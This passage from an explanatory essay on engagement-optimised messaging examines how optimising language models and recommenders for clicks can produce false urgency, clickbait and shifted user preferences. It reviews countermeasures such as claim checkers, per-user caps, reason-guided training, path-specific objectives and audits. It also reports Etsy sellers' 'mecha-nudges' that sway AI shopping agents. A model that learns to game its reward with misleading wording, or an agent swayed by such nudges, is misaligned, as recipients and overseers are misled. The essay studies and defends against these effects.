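- Every factual claim matches the sender's records, such as its prices, stock or booking calendar.
- A message mentions a deadline or a shortage only if the records contain one.
- Refusing takes no more steps than accepting, and the option is as easy to see.
- Nobody gets more than a fixed number of messages a week.

The first two limits address what Agrawal considers the main risks in particular industries: false urgency and out-of-date arrival times in food delivery, and invented prices in online shopping. Checking a claim is harder because it can become false after the message is sent. "Two appointments left" may be true when the clinic sends it at nine and false when the patient reads it at noon, so the software should either update such claims or leave them out.

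A cap on frequency has to apply to each person. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) describes a limit on the total number of notifications sent to all users. The system meets it by giving every notification a score and sending those above a common threshold. That works like charging a fixed price per message, so someone who responds often could get five a day while others get none. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a targeting system with a separate limit for each user:

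Σᵢ x(u, i, t) ≤ C for every user u and every round t,

where x is 1 if the system allocates item i to that user in that round, and 0 if not. Each round covers tens of millions of users, so size is no excuse for having only a general limit.

Rules fail when the checker misses something. In the earlier example, where 2% of drafts were lies and the clinic tested 100 drafts, the winning draft was a lie 87% of the time. A checker that catches 95% of the lies would cut that to about 10%. But drafts cost little to produce, so the clinic might then test 1,000, and the winner would be a lie 63% of the time. Limiting the number of drafts would help too.

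Some misleading messages contain no claim to check. "Appointments like this don't stay open long" suggests a shortage without stating one. If the clinic trains its language model on the drafts that pass the checker and get the most responses, the model may learn to write sentences like this.

### Training on reasons

The researchers who found that ordinary training filled headlines with the word "shocking" also tested a remedy. Their method, *knowledge-guided fine-tuning*, gives the model explanations of why headlines win as well as examples of winners. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes how it finds them:

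1. A language model reads a small batch of headline pairs and proposes reasons why the winners won, such as that they leave a question open or centre on one person.
2. The method tests each reason by whether it improves the headlines that the model writes across all the training data.
3. A search finds the best combination of reasons, and the headline model trains with that list in front of it.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can change the writing, and the list of reasons affects the direction of that change.

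Human evaluators preferred headlines from this method 38% of the time and headlines from ordinary training 31.5% of the time; the rest were presumably ties. Clickbait and exaggeration fell and the vocabulary stayed richer, although the method targeted none of these directly. Neither penalising clickbait directly nor using reasons supplied by human experts improved every measure at once. The benefit was largest with little data, and Sudhir reports much higher engagement performance with only a quarter of the A/B tests.

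This is the most encouraging result for a sender that wants both clicks and decent writing. But the method keeps a reason because it improves the headlines by the method's own measure of quality, which doesn't guarantee honesty. At the clinic, "patients act when they think appointments are running out" might well pass. Because the list of reasons is in plain words, a manager can read it and delete that line before training, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a reward model. The clinic would also have to remove the winning examples that falsely claim appointments are running out.

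*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* instead leaves the language model unchanged and steers it while it writes. One guide model pushes the wording towards engagement, another pushes it away from clickbait, and an editor can adjust the strength of each. This is convenient for a newsroom, but the guard against clickbait is still a weighted penalty, so an editor under pressure for traffic can turn it down.

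A sender can also penalize its model during training for moving away from a model it trusts. *Beyond Quality* (2025), on advertising headlines, combines such a penalty with a test of whether the source text supports each headline. The penalty works better when the trusted model rarely produces false texts. In the earlier calculation for Facebook's ad writer, lies that scored two points higher than honest texts grew from 2% of the output to 53% under a weak penalty. If only one text in 10,000 had been false at the start, the same training would have raised the share to about 0.5%. It is therefore worth cleaning up the starting model, even though training can undo part of the improvement.

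### Not rewarding a changed mind

An optimiser that acts on the same person for months can raise its score by changing what she likes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied software that picks content for users and can gain by making their tastes easier to satisfy. Their remedy is to judge each choice by three sets of tastes:

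score = E(now) + ν₁ E(at the start) + ν₂ E(without steering).

E is how much the chosen content would engage someone with those tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. "Without steering" refers to the tastes the person would have developed if the software had shown her random content. Suppose the software gets someone who likes cooking to like gambling, then shows her casinos. The first term is high, but the other two are low because she didn't like casinos originally and wouldn't have come to like them without steering.

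They tested this on simulated users, giving the three terms equal weight.

| System | Engagement, current tastes | Engagement, starting tastes | Engagement, unsteered tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-run engagement, new score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-run engagement produced the highest engagement, but with content that users would originally not have wanted at all. Training with the new score produced content they would have wanted, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would consider it small. They also designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would raise engagement, so it can't show how often real systems change tastes.

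The method also penalises changes that people welcome. If an app's reminders led someone to enjoy running, the method would lower the app's score for changing her tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution, since they know of no list that covers every harmless change.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, go further and remove the reward for using certain means. They call something, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A *path-specific objective* scores an action as if the delicate thing were as it would have been under some default action.

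In one illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into a river and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the robot's score is calculated as if the person were still there, so it gets no credit for clearing the way and takes the long path.

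At the clinic, the delicate factor is what patients believe about free appointments. The score would count only the confirmations a text would get if those beliefs stayed as they are after the plain reminder. The lie would then lose its whole advantage, while the planning reminder would keep its advantage because it works by helping patients plan.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't generally identify such effects over several steps, so a sender would need a simulation or further assumptions. A single text is an easier case. The disclosure test approximates the calculation by telling patients about the free slots, and the clinic can use its results as a score:

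| Message | Confirmations after disclosure | Minus 1 for each patient who stops the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 620 | 614 |
| Planning reminder | 658 | 651 |
| Guilt appeal | 660 | 645 |
| Hidden-cancel reminder | 670 | 661 |
| False "last chance" | 620 | 612 |

The lie now ranks last, but the hidden-cancel reminder ranks first, because knowing about the free slots doesn't make the cancel link easier to find. The rule that refusing must be as easy as accepting excludes that reminder. The guilt appeal then leads the planning reminder by two confirmations, but a penalty of one confirmation per unsubscription is enough to put the planning reminder first. If this penalty, λ, were the only safeguard, no value of it would put the planning reminder first. With the other two limits also in place, any λ between 0.25 and 38 does.

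A system with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues simulated users who grew more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a clinic's messages may frighten some patients even when the system has no incentive to frighten them.

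### Duolingo's reminders

Some senders limit the system to messages that people have already approved. Duolingo, the language app, has done this with its practice reminders. According to Duolingo, staff write the reminders, test them on a small number of learners, and add the best to a pool. A bandit algorithm then chooses one from the pool for each learner. It counts a reminder as successful when the learner completes a lesson, which is a better sign of benefit than tapping the reminder.

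The company trained the system on about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. People with long streaks (consecutive days of practice) tend to complete a lesson whatever the app sends, so the system compares each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. It also holds back reminders that the learner has seen recently, because they lose their effect. The newsletter writer Boykis reports that this raised daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by over 2%. Behavioral Scientist reports that in another test, sending the reminder 23.5 hours after the previous lesson raised daily users by 5%.

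Duolingo also limited how many notifications it sent. In *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, Mazal recalls that when he was head of product, staff could experiment with timing, wording and images, but needed a strong justification and the chief executive's approval to send more notifications. The app also pauses reminders to learners who haven't practised for five days. The message announcing the pause may make some of them feel guilty enough to practise, but it is hard to object to if the reminders do stop.

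These limits still allow a lot of pressure. The newsletter Growth Dives quotes a Duolingo message, "I'm afraid of people who skip their lessons", and calls such guilt-tripping morally questionable in an app rated for children as young as four. Mazal describes a successful late-night alert that warned people they were about to lose their streak. That alert is accurate, but Duolingo invented the streak and therefore created the loss that the learner is hurrying to avoid.

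Even completed lessons are a proxy for learning. IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn* reports that, when setting exercise difficulty, the company often had to trade off learning against engagement.

### Reviewers, published objectives and auditors

An approved pool works for a few hundred reminders, but staff can't read every message if a shop's software words each one differently. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, 2025) describes a compromise in which software selects representative adverts for people to review, and a second language model suggests improvements to the automatic checks. People still have to set the thresholds and approve the changes.

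Small samples reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. If one message in 1,000 contains a false claim, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 74% chance of seeing none. Reading the winning versions first is more efficient, because they reach the most people and are the most likely to contain any trick that raises the response rate. The clinic's manager would have to read only one text. Reviewers need authority to reject a winning version, and their judgement may suffer if their bonuses depend on the response rate.

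Publishing the objective lets outsiders see what the system is optimized for. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the predictions behind each notification, including how likely the user is to click, open the app, want the notification, and turn notifications off. This is more than most senders disclose, but the page doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell whether Facebook gives turning notifications off the same weight as two clicks or two hundred. The signals it lists for whether someone wants a notification are mostly past clicks and recent activity, so that prediction may largely be another prediction of what they will click.

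An outside auditor could ask for the weights and test the safeguards directly. For example, the auditor could add 100 drafts with known false claims to the clinic's system and count how many reach the approved list. That would measure the checker's failure rate, which the clinic otherwise has to guess. The clinic would learn little from this test about tricks the auditor hadn't thought of.

### Letting recipients set the limits

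Senders could also ask people how often they want to hear from them, which avoids having to estimate annoyance if people answer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* finds that people seldom use platforms' controls, though their choices are informative when they do. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) notes that phone owners rarely change their notification settings. Yet after spending a day without notifications for that study, more than two-thirds of participants planned to manage them differently. Leaving settings unchanged is therefore poor evidence that someone is happy with them. A sender would learn more by asking about frequency when someone signs up, and by starting everyone else at a low number.

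A personal AI agent could spare its user the effort of refusing messages. It could combine ten messages into one summary, apply a single weekly cap to all senders, or detect that a sale advertised as ending tonight was also advertised as ending last Tuesday. Detecting repeated deadlines would address false urgency in a way that no single honest sender can.

But senders would then start writing for the agent, and there is already evidence of this in online shopping. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. Their term *mecha-nudge* means a change in how a choice is presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people.

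They had a language model decide whether to select or pass over listings. They then trained one model to predict those decisions from the listing's text, and another to predict them without it. The information that a text contains about a decision is

log₂(p with the text / p without the text),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the decision that was actually made. If the text raises p from 50% to 80%, it contains 0.68 bits of information, and the average can't exceed one bit. Listings from before ChatGPT's release averaged 0.645 bits, and later ones 0.143 more. Roughly speaking, a model that gave the right answer a 78% chance from an older listing would give it 86% from a newer one.

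The timing suggests a response to AI agents. The figure jumped after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, declined, and rose again once ChatGPT could search live listings in late 2024. When Frey and Ethayarajh had a language model rephrase old listings, the figure rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-assisted writing explains little of the change. The information in the listings hardly changed for human readers. There was no clear effect in art and collectibles. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* reports that sellers there "held back" because buyers are sensitive to AI involvement.

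More information makes an agent's decision more predictable, but not necessarily more favourable to the seller or worse for the buyer. A clearer description can also make the decision more predictable. The data are observational, so they can't establish that sellers were writing for agents, and some may have copied successful rivals. Newer listings with more machine-usable information had more reviews, a rough sign of sales. An extra bit of this information was associated with 15.5% more reviews among listings the agent would select, after accounting for differences between sellers and listing age.

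An agent that screens a person's messages may be easier to influence than the person is. Frey and Ethayarajh cite experiments by Manuel Cherep and colleagues in which AI agents were more susceptible than people to nudges designed for people. If senders can test thousands of subject lines against a popular agent, they may find wording that gets past it. Users will also never see the messages it wrongly holds back. Agents that check claims against records should be harder to fool than agents that judge by tone.

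### When restraint pays

A sender might accept limits out of self-interest, since it loses future profit when people unsubscribe. Suppose a shop with a million subscribers sends an extra email that brings in $10,000 of profit but leads 1,000 people to unsubscribe, each of whom would have brought in $15 of later profit. The shop loses $5,000 overall, but a test that counts only the immediate profit shows a $10,000 gain.

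Mazal tells a story that Groupon's chief executive passed on to Duolingo's. Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, had long sent one email a day. A second daily email did well in a test, so the company kept adding more, up to five a day, until email suddenly lost most of its effect. People who had opted out during the tests stayed opted out after the tests ended. The story is second-hand, but it persuaded Duolingo to limit how many messages it sent.

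Trials provide better evidence. Behavioral Scientist reports an estimate that losing future donors cut the Danish charity's total gain from its appeal by a third. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's analysts, Facebook sent far fewer notifications, keeping those it expected users to rate five out of five, and use recovered over a year. *Should I send this notification* describes a system that estimates the long-term value of each notification and sends significantly fewer than simpler systems without reducing engagement.

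The clinic also has a selfish reason to drop its false "last chance" text. After missed visits are subtracted, that text brings in 610 patients per 1,000, while the planning reminder brings in 625. But the guilt appeal brings in 630, so a clinic acting only in its own interest would not choose the text that serves patients best.

Restraint benefits the sender least when recipients can't detect the harm or the sender doesn't need them again. A political campaign that ends on election day loses little by overusing its mailing list in the last week. A shop that advertises false deadlines keeps the profit if its customers never find out, and it may take sales from an honest competitor.

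A crowded inbox creates a similar problem even among honest senders. None of the ten apps in the earlier example would gain if it alone went back to one notification a day, but the maker of the phone's operating system could impose that limit on all of them at once.
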